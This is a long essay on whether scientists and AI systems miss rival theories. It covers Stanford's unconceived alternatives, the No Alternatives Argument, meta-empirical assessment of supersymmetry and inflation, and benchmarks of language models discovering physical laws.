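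After the Second World War, governments began to pay for most academic research, and panels of scientists decided which proposals to fund. The physicist Luis Alvarez called this system of peer review the century's "greatest disaster" for science, and said that no group of peers would have approved his 72-inch bubble chamber. Stanford also cites two experiments on how reviewers judge finished research. In 1977 Michael Mahoney found that referees rated a manuscript's methods, as well as its conclusions, more highly when it agreed with their presumed views. In 2000 Resch and colleagues sent reviewers made-up studies of medical treatments. The reviewers rated the studies of conventional treatments more highly than those of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong.

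The third change is the growth of very large, expensive projects. Stanford thinks these also leave scientists with less freedom to challenge accepted theories.

Better communication may not help as much as Godfrey-Smith hopes. Stanford cites Kevin Zollman's work on idealised scientific communities. Zollman found that members who share more information agree sooner but are more likely to agree on the wrong theory, because they drop the alternatives too early. Oriti makes a similar point about real science, where a theory may win because it received more attention before scientists had time to discover its competitors' strengths.

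Stanford's evidence that reviewers dislike unorthodox work is persuasive, but it mostly concerns the rejection of ideas scientists have already had, rather than the failure to think of them. Still, without funding, a rival theory may never become definite enough to test, and scientists who expect rejection may stop looking for rivals.

The history doesn't fit Stanford's argument very neatly either. Darwin and Galton had all the freedom he admires, yet they are two of his main examples of scientists who failed to consider rival theories. Salaried professors and researchers created most of quantum mechanics in the 1920s, long after science became a profession. Peer-reviewed grants came later and may have done more damage than professional careers did, but showing this would require evidence about science since 1945.

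### Are new papers less disruptive?

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They analysed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 using the CD index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on, or alongside it. For each paper, the index is

CD = (1/n) × sum over later papers of (f − 2fb)

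Here n is the number of later papers that cite the paper, its references, or both. For each later paper, f is 1 if it cites the paper and b is 1 if it cites any of the paper's references; otherwise each is 0. A later paper therefore adds 1 if it cites only the paper, subtracts 1 if it cites both, and adds nothing if it cites only the references. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. Five years after publication, James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA had an index of 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used existing theorems to develop a way of calculating electronic structure, had an index of −0.22, although it also led to a Nobel Prize.

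Park and colleagues found that the average disruption score of papers fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010 in the physical sciences, and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. They found similar declines in four other databases and among papers in leading journals. However, the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed nearly constant.

That last finding counts against the idea that more science means a better search for rivals. Fahrbach's doubling times imply that 10 to 20 times as many papers were published in 2010 as in 1945. If the number of major departures hardly changed, most of the extra work went into developing existing ideas. That work may have tested accepted theories more thoroughly, as Fahrbach says, but it doesn't seem to have produced many more alternatives to them.

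In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues, including Sylvia Wenmackers, argued that the decline was largely an artefact of missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, later papers can't cite any of them, so b is 0 and the paper gets the maximum index of 1 once anyone cites it. Such records are more common for older papers. If 30% of the papers from an early year had no listed references and the rest averaged zero, the average for that year would be 0.3. The average would then fall as record-keeping improved, even if science didn't change. Holst and colleagues reported that most of the papers concerned do have references, which the databases had failed to record.

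Park and colleagues replied that a statistically significant decline remains when these papers are excluded, and that their critics had used a database with many more faulty records. It therefore seems more certain that there was some decline than that it was as large as first reported. Park and colleagues also found that paper titles use a less varied vocabulary than they once did, which doesn't depend on citations. But they measured variety as the ratio of different words to total words, which tends to fall as the number of titles grows, because common words keep recurring.

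Even a large decline in the CD index wouldn't show that scientists are missing more rival theories. Papers might become less disruptive because scientists have stopped looking for radical alternatives, as Stanford's view would suggest, or because the main theories are correct and only details remain, as realists would argue. The index can't distinguish these explanations. It also gives high scores to useful new laboratory methods, even if they change no theory in their field.

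### Could past scientists have done better?

Past failures to think of alternatives are likely to recur only if their causes persist. Sample (2015), in *Stanford’s Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, objects that Stanford never says what prevented Darwin from thinking of the alternative. The cause might have been a personal bias or something about his society.

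Stanford replies that he doesn't need to know. If the assumptions of their time kept past scientists from seeing serious alternatives, the assumptions of our time presumably do the same to us. This is a reasonable warning, but we can't infer from it how often we miss them. Some assumptions restrict the imagination much more than others, and scientists have discovered and dropped some of the worst.

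Sample is more interested in whether we can criticise scientists for missing ideas that they could not have had in their period. Sample borrows from the philosopher Richard Feldman the idea that a role can bring obligations that a person is unable to meet, just as a tenant still owes the rent when the money has run out. On this view, if scientists' circumstances kept them from thinking of a theory's rivals, that alone does not entitle them to believe the theory. When Stanford says that an alternative was "available" to Darwin, he is partly judging what a scientist ought to have thought of.

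This explains why Stanford's cases bother people who have no stake in the debate about realism, but it sets a higher standard than it needs to. A scientist who can't think of the missing theory can still notice that her list of theories may be incomplete and lower her confidence. Lewes and Delpino did roughly this with pangenesis. So it's fair to criticise Darwin for his private confidence in pangenesis, but much less so for not inventing Galton's theory.

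### What evidence would settle the matter

A better study would count missed rivals directly. Historians could randomly sample theories from standard textbooks of 1850, 1900 and 1950, since textbooks of the time include the theories that later failed. For each theory, they would ask whether scientists eventually replaced it, whether the evidence of the day already made the replacement worth testing, and whether anybody had thought of the replacement by then. The last question matters because scientists sometimes know of a rival and reject it, as many geologists did with continental drift before plate tectonics.

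A fair comparison would give each sample of theories the same amount of time to fail. Theories from 1850 have had more than 170 years and those from 1950 fewer than 80, so the comparison might follow each group for 70 years. Suppose that in that time scientists found previously missed rivals to 30 of 100 theories from 1850 but only 5 of 100 from 1950. A realist would say that the later theories had fewer rivals left to find, while Stanford could say that a more conservative community had found fewer of the rivals that existed.

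Historians could also decide between them by measuring how long each rival took to appear after the evidence began to support it. Galton published the stirp theory seven years after Darwin published pangenesis, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit 33 years after Newcomb measured the discrepancy. If these delays have become shorter, scientists have probably become better at finding rivals, but if they have become longer, Stanford is probably right about conservatism.

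Recent delays will look shorter than they are, though. If the evidence has supported a rival since 1990 but nobody has proposed it yet, it won't appear in the count, so no recorded delay that began in 1990 can be longer than 36 years. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends before every patient has relapsed, but they can correct for it because they know how many patients are still well. Historians can't make the same correction because they don't know how many rivals nobody has thought of yet.

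## Does a search that finds no rival count as evidence?

Nobody can count the rivals that scientists have missed, but we often know how long they have searched without finding one. No experiment has confirmed string theory, which describes elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings, in the decades since physicists proposed it. Its supporters trust it partly because they know of no other promising way to describe gravity together with the other forces. In ordinary life, a search that finds nothing is evidence. If we have emptied every drawer of a desk without finding a passport, it probably isn't in the desk. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that under certain conditions, failing to find a rival to a theory is evidence for that theory.

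### The argument and its conditions

The theorem uses four quantities:

- T: the theory is empirically adequate, which means that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F: scientists have searched for an alternative and have not found one.
- Y: the number of alternatives that exist. An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints as the theory, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments.
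- D: the difficulty of finding an alternative, which depends on the problem and on the scientists' ability and resources.

Theories that make all the same predictions count as one theory, so Kukla's constructions are not alternatives in this sense. Versions of a theory that differ only in a parameter's value also count as one, so Hall's adjusted exponent would hardly be a rival to Newton's law.

The theorem has five conditions:

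1. If we already knew how many alternatives exist, learning that nobody had found one would tell us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes an empty search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be adequate.
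5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that we consider possible, the larger one makes both an empty search and the theory's adequacy less likely.

Under these conditions, P(T | F) is greater than P(T). The proof is easiest to follow when there are only two possibilities, say no alternatives or three, and a single level of difficulty. Let y₀ and y₃ be the probabilities of the two possibilities, t₀ and t₃ the probability that the theory is adequate in each, and f₀ and f₃ the probability of an empty search in each. The first condition lets us multiply t by f within each possibility, and a little algebra then gives

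P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = y₀ × y₃ × (t₀ − t₃) × (f₀ − f₃)

Every factor on the right is positive, so T and F occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, and F therefore raises the probability of T. In the general case, the right-hand side is a sum of such terms, one for each pair of numbers at each level of difficulty. No term is negative, and the fifth condition makes at least one positive.

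For example, suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, t₀ is 0.8, t₃ is 0.2, f₀ is 1 and f₃ is 0.6. The difference is then 0.06, and an empty search raises the probability that the theory is adequate from 50% to 57.5%.

The theorem still holds if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we aren't certain that there are. Someone who was certain would learn nothing from a search that finds no rival, and Dawid and colleagues call such a sceptic dogmatic. That seems fair, but someone who merely thinks it very likely that there are infinitely many isn't dogmatic, and she will still learn very little from the search.

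They also prove that if the expected number of alternatives is finite, no evidence can make it infinite, because evidence that had a probability of 0.1, for example, can multiply the expected number by at most ten. This isn't much comfort to a realist, though, since a single missed rival is enough to make her wrong.

The second condition is the most doubtful, since a problem may be hard precisely because it has few solutions. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general theorem that doesn't need this condition. Van Basshuysen objects in *Dawid et al.’s No Alternatives Argument* that the proof begs the question to an empiricist, because it would persuade only people who already agreed with it. The proof does assume that having fewer alternatives makes a theory more likely to fit future observations, and an empiricist may well ask what supports that assumption.

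### How much an empty search is worth

The theorem doesn't determine how large the increase is. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the argument can't guarantee more than a negligible increase, which would make it useless for defending untested theories. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors needed for a significant increase are plausible in a successful research field.

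The disagreement is easier to see if we rewrite Dellsén's formula in terms of the miss rate m, the probability that the search finds nothing even though a rival exists (his 1 − s). If q is the probability, before the search, that no rival exists, and the search never reports a rival that isn't there, then

P(no rival | nothing found) = q / (q + (1 − q) × m)

| Miss rate | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
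|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 22% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 91% | 71% |
| 1% | 99% | 96% |

If a search misses nine out of ten rivals, finding none is very weak evidence. Menon and Dawid can both be right about the theorem, because its conditions are consistent with every row of this table.

The miss rate also depends on how many rivals there are. Suppose scientists have a 10% chance of finding any particular rival. If only one exists, they will miss it 90% of the time. If 20 exist and the chances are independent, they will miss all of them only about 12% of the time. So a search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against the existence of many rivals than against the existence of just one. But the chances may not be independent. If all 20 rivals contradict something that everybody takes for granted, scientists may miss all of them for the same reason.

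The miss rate is usually unknown, so a search that finds nothing is also evidence that the search was poor. Suppose a search is equally likely to be good, missing an existing rival 10% of the time, or poor, missing it 90% of the time. A reader of Stanford might put the probability that no rival exists at only 10%. If the search finds nothing, that probability rises to 18%, but the probability that the search was poor rises from 50% to 83%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that an empty search may do more to confirm that the problem is too hard for current science than to confirm the theory, and they have no general proof that it won't.

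### What Stanford's cases reveal about the miss rate

Each of Stanford's cases counts as a miss, but misses alone aren't enough to calculate how often searches fail. We would also have to specify how long a search lasts. A search for rivals to pangenesis would have missed Galton's theory if it had ended in 1870, but would have found it if it had ended in 1880.

Failing to find a rival is also different from not looking for one. Biologists had not spent decades searching for a rival to pangenesis when Galton proposed one, so the case is poor evidence about the long and determined searches that Dawid has in mind. Newton's mechanics is a more worrying case because physicists worked with it for more than two centuries, but most of them were using the theory rather than trying to replace it. A theory's age is therefore a bad measure of how thoroughly scientists have searched for rivals. This applies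 just as much to the photon theory and Mendelian genetics, whose age Dellsén counts in their favour. If Stanford is right that funding discourages radical proposals, a large modern community may also search less for rivals than its size suggests.

### Track records and unexpected explanations

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, accepts that a failure to find alternatives can't by itself show whether few exist or scientists have not been clever or diligent enough to find them. He adds two other arguments to decide between these explanations.

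One way to judge whether a theory has few alternatives is to look at its field's track record. If similar theories have usually passed their tests, they probably had few alternatives, and scientists' limited ability to think of alternatives wouldn't explain that success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory survives testing 80% of the time in a field with few alternatives and 20% of the time in a field with many. A record of eight survivors out of ten theories is then 4⁶, or 4,096, times more likely in a field with few alternatives than in one with many.

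That factor is very large, but it applies to a new theory only if the new theory resembles the old ones in the right way. Since the search found no rival, Dawid suggests comparing the new theory with earlier theories that also had no known rivals. This is sensible, though resemblance can still mislead, as it did when astronomers looked for Vulcan after their success with Neptune.

The other argument concerns unexpected explanations. A theory that physicists developed to solve one problem sometimes turns out to solve several others. We would expect this if only a few theories were possible, since each would have to solve many of the problems, but not if there were far more possible theories than problems. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (Wolf, 2023) gives the example of gauge symmetry, a mathematical principle in particle physics. Physicists introduced it to deal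 with infinities in their calculations, and it later provided a framework for explaining all the elementary particles. Pangenesis isn't an example of unexpected explanation, because Darwin designed it from the start to cover all the facts on his list. Dawid points out that even a real surprise is inconclusive, because the problems may be connected for some deeper reason unrelated to the theory.

Dawid calls the use of all three arguments meta-empirical assessment. He thinks none of them is enough alone, but two or three together can give a theory substantial support. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. Nearly all physicists trusted it before experimenters found the Higgs particle in 2012. He doesn't claim that such arguments can replace experiments, and says they have never settled a question in any science.

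His conclusion is also more modest than the realist's. He asks whether a theory is viable, meaning that its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect within some range, such as up to a certain energy. An instrumentalist could accept this conclusion, so even if the argument succeeds, it supports relying on a theory's predictions more than believing its claims about unobservable things.

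Critics also doubt that physicists define the search fairly. Oriti argues that "no alternatives" often means only that no rival is as well developed as the favoured theory, or that physicists have ruled the rivals out by definition. Wolf reports Carlo Rovelli's example of loop quantum gravity, a competitor to string theory whose supporters also consider it the only game in town, given their own assumptions. Each group may be right that nothing else satisfies its assumptions. But if an assumption is mistaken, a rival that violates it still matters to whether the theory is right, and the search will have missed it. An astronomer in 1882 who required every theory of gravity to use flat space could not have found rivals of the kind Einstein later proposed, however hard he looked.

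### A worked case: supersymmetry

In their model of supersymmetry, Dawid and Wells put numbers on the explanations physicists may have missed. Much of the case for supersymmetry depends on another untested idea, grand unification, in which the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces are a single force at extremely high energies. The calculated strengths of the three forces come close to meeting at one point as energy increases, and they come much closer if the known particles have supersymmetric partners. Dawid and Wells estimate that the strengths would meet this closely by accident about once in a thousand times.

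An accident is not the only alternative, since there may be an explanation that nobody has thought of. Dawid and Wells give this a prior of 1.25% for an optimist about theory building, 2.5% for a neutral physicist and 5% for a pessimist. If such an explanation would make the meeting certain, then for the neutral physicist

P(forces meet | neither idea is right) = 0.001 × 0.975 + 1 × 0.025 ≈ 0.026

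Almost all of this comes from the unconceived explanation. The combination of supersymmetry and grand unification makes the meeting roughly certain, so for the neutral physicist the evidence favours the combination by about 38 to 1, rather than 1,000 to 1. The ratio is about 74 to 1 for the optimist and 20 to 1 for the pessimist. Even if the odds of an accident were one in 10¹⁶, the neutral physicist's ratio would still be only 40 to 1. Dawid and Wells think it is seldom wise to put the chance of an unknown explanation below 1%, and under that rule no coincidence, however unlikely, can favour a theory by more than 100 to 1.

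The full model does this for several pieces of evidence at once. It starts with four basic theories (with or without supersymmetry, and with or without grand unification) and adds every combination of five possible further explanations to each, which makes 128 theories.

| | Optimist | Neutral | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for supersymmetry at fairly low energies | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Prior for an unconceived explanation of the forces meeting | 1.25% | 2.5% | 5% |
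| Probability of supersymmetry before the collider results | 82% | 69% | 22% |
| Probability after them | 61% | 54% | 19% |

The optimist and the neutral physicist have the same prior for supersymmetry. Their later differences come from how they treat other explanations, known and unknown.

The Large Hadron Collider's search for the partners also found none, but its miss rate is much better understood because physicists can calculate which partners the collider would have produced and detected. Dawid and Wells assume that half the probability of supersymmetry belongs to versions in which many of the partners are too heavy to find, so the miss rate is 50%. Taken alone, finding no partners would lower the optimist's probability from 82% to about 70%, the neutral physicist's from 69% to about 53%, and the pessimist's from 22% to about 12%.

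Meanwhile, the Higgs particle turned out to be fairly light, as supersymmetry predicts. In the model, this result has a probability of 0.9 if supersymmetry is right and 0.3 if neither supersymmetry nor grand unification is. This restores most of the confidence the pessimist had lost. But the surviving versions of supersymmetry no longer explain why the Higgs particle's mass is so far below the energies at which gravity becomes strong. The optimist had relied heavily on this explanation, so she loses the most confidence, and her doubt about supersymmetry roughly doubles from 18% to 39%.

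The result depends heavily on the assumption about heavy partners. If the optimist had given the heavy versions only a tenth of the probability, the missing partners alone would have lowered her confidence from 82% to about 31%.

The low priors for unconceived explanations matter even more, and they come from the physicists' general attitude and experience, not from any measured miss rate. Dawid and Wells consider their pessimist about as pessimistic as one can reasonably be, but Stanford would surely be more pessimistic. If we raise her prior for an unconceived explanation to 50%, both for the meeting of the forces and for the way known particles fit the patterns of grand unification, and leave her other numbers alone, she ends up giving supersymmetry about 6%, hardly more than the 5% she started with. The model shows what follows from trusting physicists to have found most of the good explanations,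 but it gives someone who doubts that little reason to change her mind.

### Cosmic inflation

Cosmic inflation is the theory that the universe expanded enormously in its first moments. It would explain, for instance, why opposite sides of the sky have almost the same temperature. Its supporters point to some successful predictions, but the evidence is not conclusive, so inflation is a natural case for Dawid's method.

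Wolf finds that inflation does well on only one of the three arguments: it explains an impressive range of things that it was not designed to explain. He thinks it is too early to say that inflation has no alternatives, because cosmologists are still assessing the existing ones. He also rejects the argument from the track record, disagreeing with Dawid and Casey McCoy, who had applied the method to inflation themselves. He thinks a track record supports a new theory only when well-tested theories would break down without it. The Higgs mechanism met this standard, since without something like it the equations of particle physics gave impossible probabilities at high energies. The standard theories of particles and the universe are consistent without inflation, which only explains some of their puzzling features. Wolf concludes that the case for inflation is not yet compelling, although later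 work could strengthen it.

Wolf's standard seems good because it reduces the need to judge which theories are similar. It also makes the argument from the track record much harder to use, since few untested theories are indispensable to physics.

### When a machine does the searching

An AI system can search for rival explanations much faster than people can, but the same formula applies when it finds none. Suppose the designers of a guardrail think there is a 20% chance that some explanation not yet on the system's list makes a proposed action dangerous. The system searches and finds no such explanation. If its miss rate is 10%, the chance falls to about 2%. If its miss rate is 90%, the chance falls only to about 18%.

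The amount of searching is a poor guide to the miss rate. A system might score a billion explanations that are all variations on the ones it started with. Repeating the search helps only if the repetitions fail for different reasons. Ten independent searches that each miss a rival half the time would all miss it about once in a thousand times. But if there is a 10% chance that the system can't produce the rival at all, perhaps because nothing in its training resembles that rival, the combined miss rate never falls below 10%. Someone who started with even odds that a rival existed could never become more than 91% confident that there was none, even after a million searches.

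Dawid's supporting arguments apply to machines too, with some adjustment. Designers can check how often the system's favoured explanations have held up in later tests, but a good record on familiar questions may not carry over to a new kind of action. An explanation that unexpectedly accounts for further facts deserves some extra trust. However, a system that sees all the data before it writes its explanations is in the same position as Darwin with pangenesis, so designers would have to hold some data back to see whether the explanations also account for facts the system hasn't seen.

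Designers can hide a known explanation from a system, check whether the system finds it, and repeat the test with thousands of other explanations. Historians can't test the biologists of 1868 this way. Without such tests, designers don't know which row of the table describes their system.

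## Do AI systems propose explanations people have missed?

Researchers have recently tried two ways of hiding a known explanation from an AI system. Some invent a world whose laws are in no textbook, and others train a system only on text written before people discovered a theory.

### Simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 22 simulated worlds where particles move under unusual laws. In one world the force between particles keeps switching between attraction and repulsion. In another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. A model gets up to 16 rounds to work out the law. In each round it can release test particles and choose when to measure them, and it receives slightly noisy readings of their positions. It can also have a program fit the free parameters in a law it has proposed. At the end it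 submits a written explanation and computer code that predicts how particles move.

To pass, the code must predict the paths of new particles with an average squared error below 10% of the paths' natural variation. The explanation must also score at least 0.9 out of 1 when another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades it against a rubric written by experts. The second requirement exists because a formula can fit the data without identifying what is going on.

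| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts | Average explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and two gpt-oss models | 0% | 0% | 0.10 to 0.23 |

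With five attempts at each world, Opus 4.7 solved half of them. It would have solved about 78% if every attempt had a 26.4% chance of success, but it succeeded repeatedly on some worlds and never on others.

The models did worst where the world had hidden structure. In the world with invisible matter, 20 visible particles and ten hidden ones pull on the test particles. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made five attempts each, and neither proposed hidden sources. Opus assumed the visible particles pulled harder, while GPT-5.5 added a force towards the centre or made up orbits for the background particles. In one run, Opus measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could produce, and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion.

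These models have certainly read about dark matter and the discovery of Neptune, so they missed an explanation they already had the concepts for, as Darwin apparently did in 1868. Another world contained three kinds of particle, one of which repelled the test particles. All ten attempts ended with a law that treated the particles as identical, but in two of them Opus worked out from the data that the particles differed, then dismissed this as overfitting. So some of the failures came from rejecting an idea rather than failing to think of it.

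Wiemann and colleagues also had Opus 4.7 sort 50 failed runs by their main cause, so the counts are rough. In 15 runs, the main cause was that the model had not considered the right kind of law. This was the most common cause for GPT-5.5 (9 of its 20 failures). For Opus, the most common cause was not designing experiments that could separate its favoured theory from a rival (8 of 30).

Two of Opus's runs on the world with the switching force show how much the choice of experiment matters. In one, it measured over long periods, saw the particles' velocities oscillate and found the law. In the other, it concluded from early measurements that the force was steady, then chose even shorter times, which were too short to reveal any change in the force. Scientist AI would face the same danger if it chose experiments using only theories it had already thought of.

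The benchmark includes no human scores, so we can't tell whether physicists would have done better in 16 rounds. Its results will also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% of the worlds in one attempt, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.4, and companies have released stronger models since. The judge may also have scored one published example too harshly. Qwen3.5 predicted the paths almost exactly with an inverse-square law, but got half marks because it didn't recognise the unusual mathematical operator behind the force. In two dimensions, one version of that operator produces exactly an inverse-square force.

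### Can a language model make Einstein's jump?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't invent theories like general relativity. He borrows a diagram in which Einstein showed scientists jumping from experience to axioms, then deducing consequences they can check against experience. The philosopher Charles Peirce called this kind of jump "abduction", which means inferring a cause or a new rule that would explain a surprising result.

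Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by generalising from data. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, with Mercury's orbit its one known failure, so a system trained to reduce prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce. Deduction couldn't have supplied the axioms either, because it starts from them. Einstein reached the most important one, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, by imagining what people would experience while falling or inside an accelerating box. Language models have no physical experience, so Zahavy calls them "structurally incapable" of arriving at such an axiom. He grants that a current model could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity if given Einstein's axioms.

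A theory can fit the data and still conflict with another theory, which weakens the argument about data. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. Zahavy himself says this kind of conflict motivated Einstein, and he thinks an AI system could find contradictions in the scientific literature. A system that found this conflict would have had a reason to seek a new theory of gravity even if Newton's predictions had been perfect.

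The argument's weakest step is assuming that anyone who finds the principle must find it the way Einstein did. Physicists had shown to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and had published the result in words and numbers. Without imagining any sensation, someone could read that result and wonder why two quantities with different definitions are always equal. Every physicist of the time also knew what falling felt like, so physical experience does little to explain why Einstein found the principle and the others didn't.

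*Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) disputes the claim that every act of abduction needs continuous contact with the physical world. It points out that one documented counterexample can refute the claim that machines cannot make abductive jumps, but can't show that they make them often or reliably. Even a complete refutation of Zahavy would leave open whether to trust a system's search, because that depends on how often the search succeeds.

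*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) explains the difficulty differently. On its account, systems introduce new axioms when they face contradictions they can't leave unexplained, while corrections and revised assumptions can account for small discrepancies. This fits the cases in which astronomers explained Mercury's orbit with dust and Opus attributed a discrepancy to noise. It fits Einstein less well if Zahavy is right that Newton's theory faced no crisis.

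Zahavy reports no experiment of his own, but *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests part of his claim. It gave 14 models problems whose data suggest an obvious default answer. On the main set, three commercial models gave the default in 106 of 108 trials. When added constraints ruled out the default, these models found the correct alternative in 159 of 162. So they can abandon an obvious answer when given a clear reason to. However, the researchers supplied the constraints and defined the possible answers, while Einstein had to work out both for himself.

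### Models trained only on old text

A more direct test would be to train a model only on text written before 1905 and see whether it can discover special relativity. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, a page on an anonymous website, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis has proposed this as a test of human-level AI and says current systems would clearly fail it.

Estimating a miss rate would take more than one theory. Researchers could choose, say, 40 theories that the evidence supported at the cut-off date but nobody had proposed, and give the model that evidence. If it proposed ten of the theories within a fixed number of attempts, its miss rate would be 75%. With only 40 theories, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

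Several such models exist, but most are small. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, which was trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. It has 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It imitates the style of the period well but isn't very coherent. For example, it generated a passage about photography in which the exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

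The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a larger model on text from before 1900. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that the model has 3.3 billion parameters and that Hla tried to remove every reference to later physics from its training text. Mentat says that a hobbyist's model, probably this one, produced flashes of relativity and then explained particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers". This anecdote is weak evidence for either side because it is anonymous and the model is small.

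Talkie-1930 is larger still, with 13 billion parameters. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* describes how Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine trained it on English text published before 1931. The model can't show whether a machine could discover relativity, despite the article's title, because Einstein had published both of his theories of relativity by 1915. It would be better suited to testing whether a machine could make a later discovery, such as nuclear fission.

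The main technical problem is leakage of later knowledge into the training text. A library may list a modern edition under the year of the original, or an old book may have a new introduction. Suppose six of the ten theories the model found in the example had leaked. Without those six, it would have found four of 34, so its miss rate would be 88% instead of 75%.

It is hard to detect whether text from after a model's cut-off has leaked into its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks which of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 a model can recall. If it recalls events from after its cut-off, later text has leaked in. But a weak model may recall nothing from any period, so a failure to recall later events is evidence against leakage only if researchers have first shown that the model knows about earlier ones.

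Researchers can also test a training cut-off by measuring how much probability a model assigns to descriptions of later events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does this for a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off in 1840, and finds that the model assigns less probability to events after that date, as it should if the cut-off worked. But some models of older text show a similar drop even though their training text doesn't stop at 1840, so the drop doesn't prove that the cut-off worked. Tests based on historical events might also miss a few leaked paragraphs about physics, which could be enough to spoil a test on relativity.

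The person testing a model can also give away the answer by choosing which evidence to show it. Presenting Mercury's orbit alongside measurements of inertial and gravitational mass already does part of Einstein's work for the model.

A failure is also hard to interpret, because a small model may fail at everything difficult. Researchers could check this by removing a theory that was well known before the cut-off, such as Maxwell's theory of light, from the training data and testing whether the model can rediscover it. Even a well-run test would only measure performance on theories that people eventually thought of, and theories that no one has thought of may be harder to find.

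### How alike are the ideas of different systems?

One system might find what another misses, but only if the two have different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured similarity with embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79% of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

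In the paper's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. The answers formed two groups when plotted in two dimensions, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline for judging how much models repeat themselves, because two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. They found that answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original tests. The models were therefore repeating themselves, though less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggested.

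Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the claim that the answers fall into two groups. In their own sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% used a river, and the rest were scattered among 36 other comparisons. Most of the rarer ones appeared only when a model offered a list instead of a single metaphor. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so without human answers nobody can tell whether the models' metaphors are less varied than people's.

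A model's rare answers matter more than its most common one in the search for unconceived alternatives. An idea that makes up 1% of a model's answers has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, but more attempts won't help if the model never produces the idea. Schaeffer and colleagues found that better prompts reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance.

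Metaphors are very different from scientific theories. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with scientific hypotheses in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They gave 12 models from four companies 102 papers on materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between hypotheses from different companies' models. For the biology papers, the averages were 0.76 and 0.69.

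Bisht and colleagues conclude that the models converge, but Schaeffer's result weakens this inference. If different ideas about one topic can easily have a similarity of 0.7, then a similarity of 0.64 doesn't show that two models proposed the same hypothesis.

The same problem affects their count of distinct hypotheses. They used the Vendi score, which is meant to be 1 if all the hypotheses are identical and 10 if ten hypotheses have nothing in common. Ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9 for the materials papers, and one hypothesis from each of ten models scored 3.6. If every pair among ten hypotheses has the same similarity s, the standard formula gives

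score = exp(−a ln a − 9b ln b), where a = (1 + 9s) / 10 and b = (1 − s) / 10

For s = 0.7 this is about 3.2, so ten quite different hypotheses about one paper could score lower than the ten models did. The experiment would have been much more informative if ten scientists had also read the papers and proposed hypotheses.

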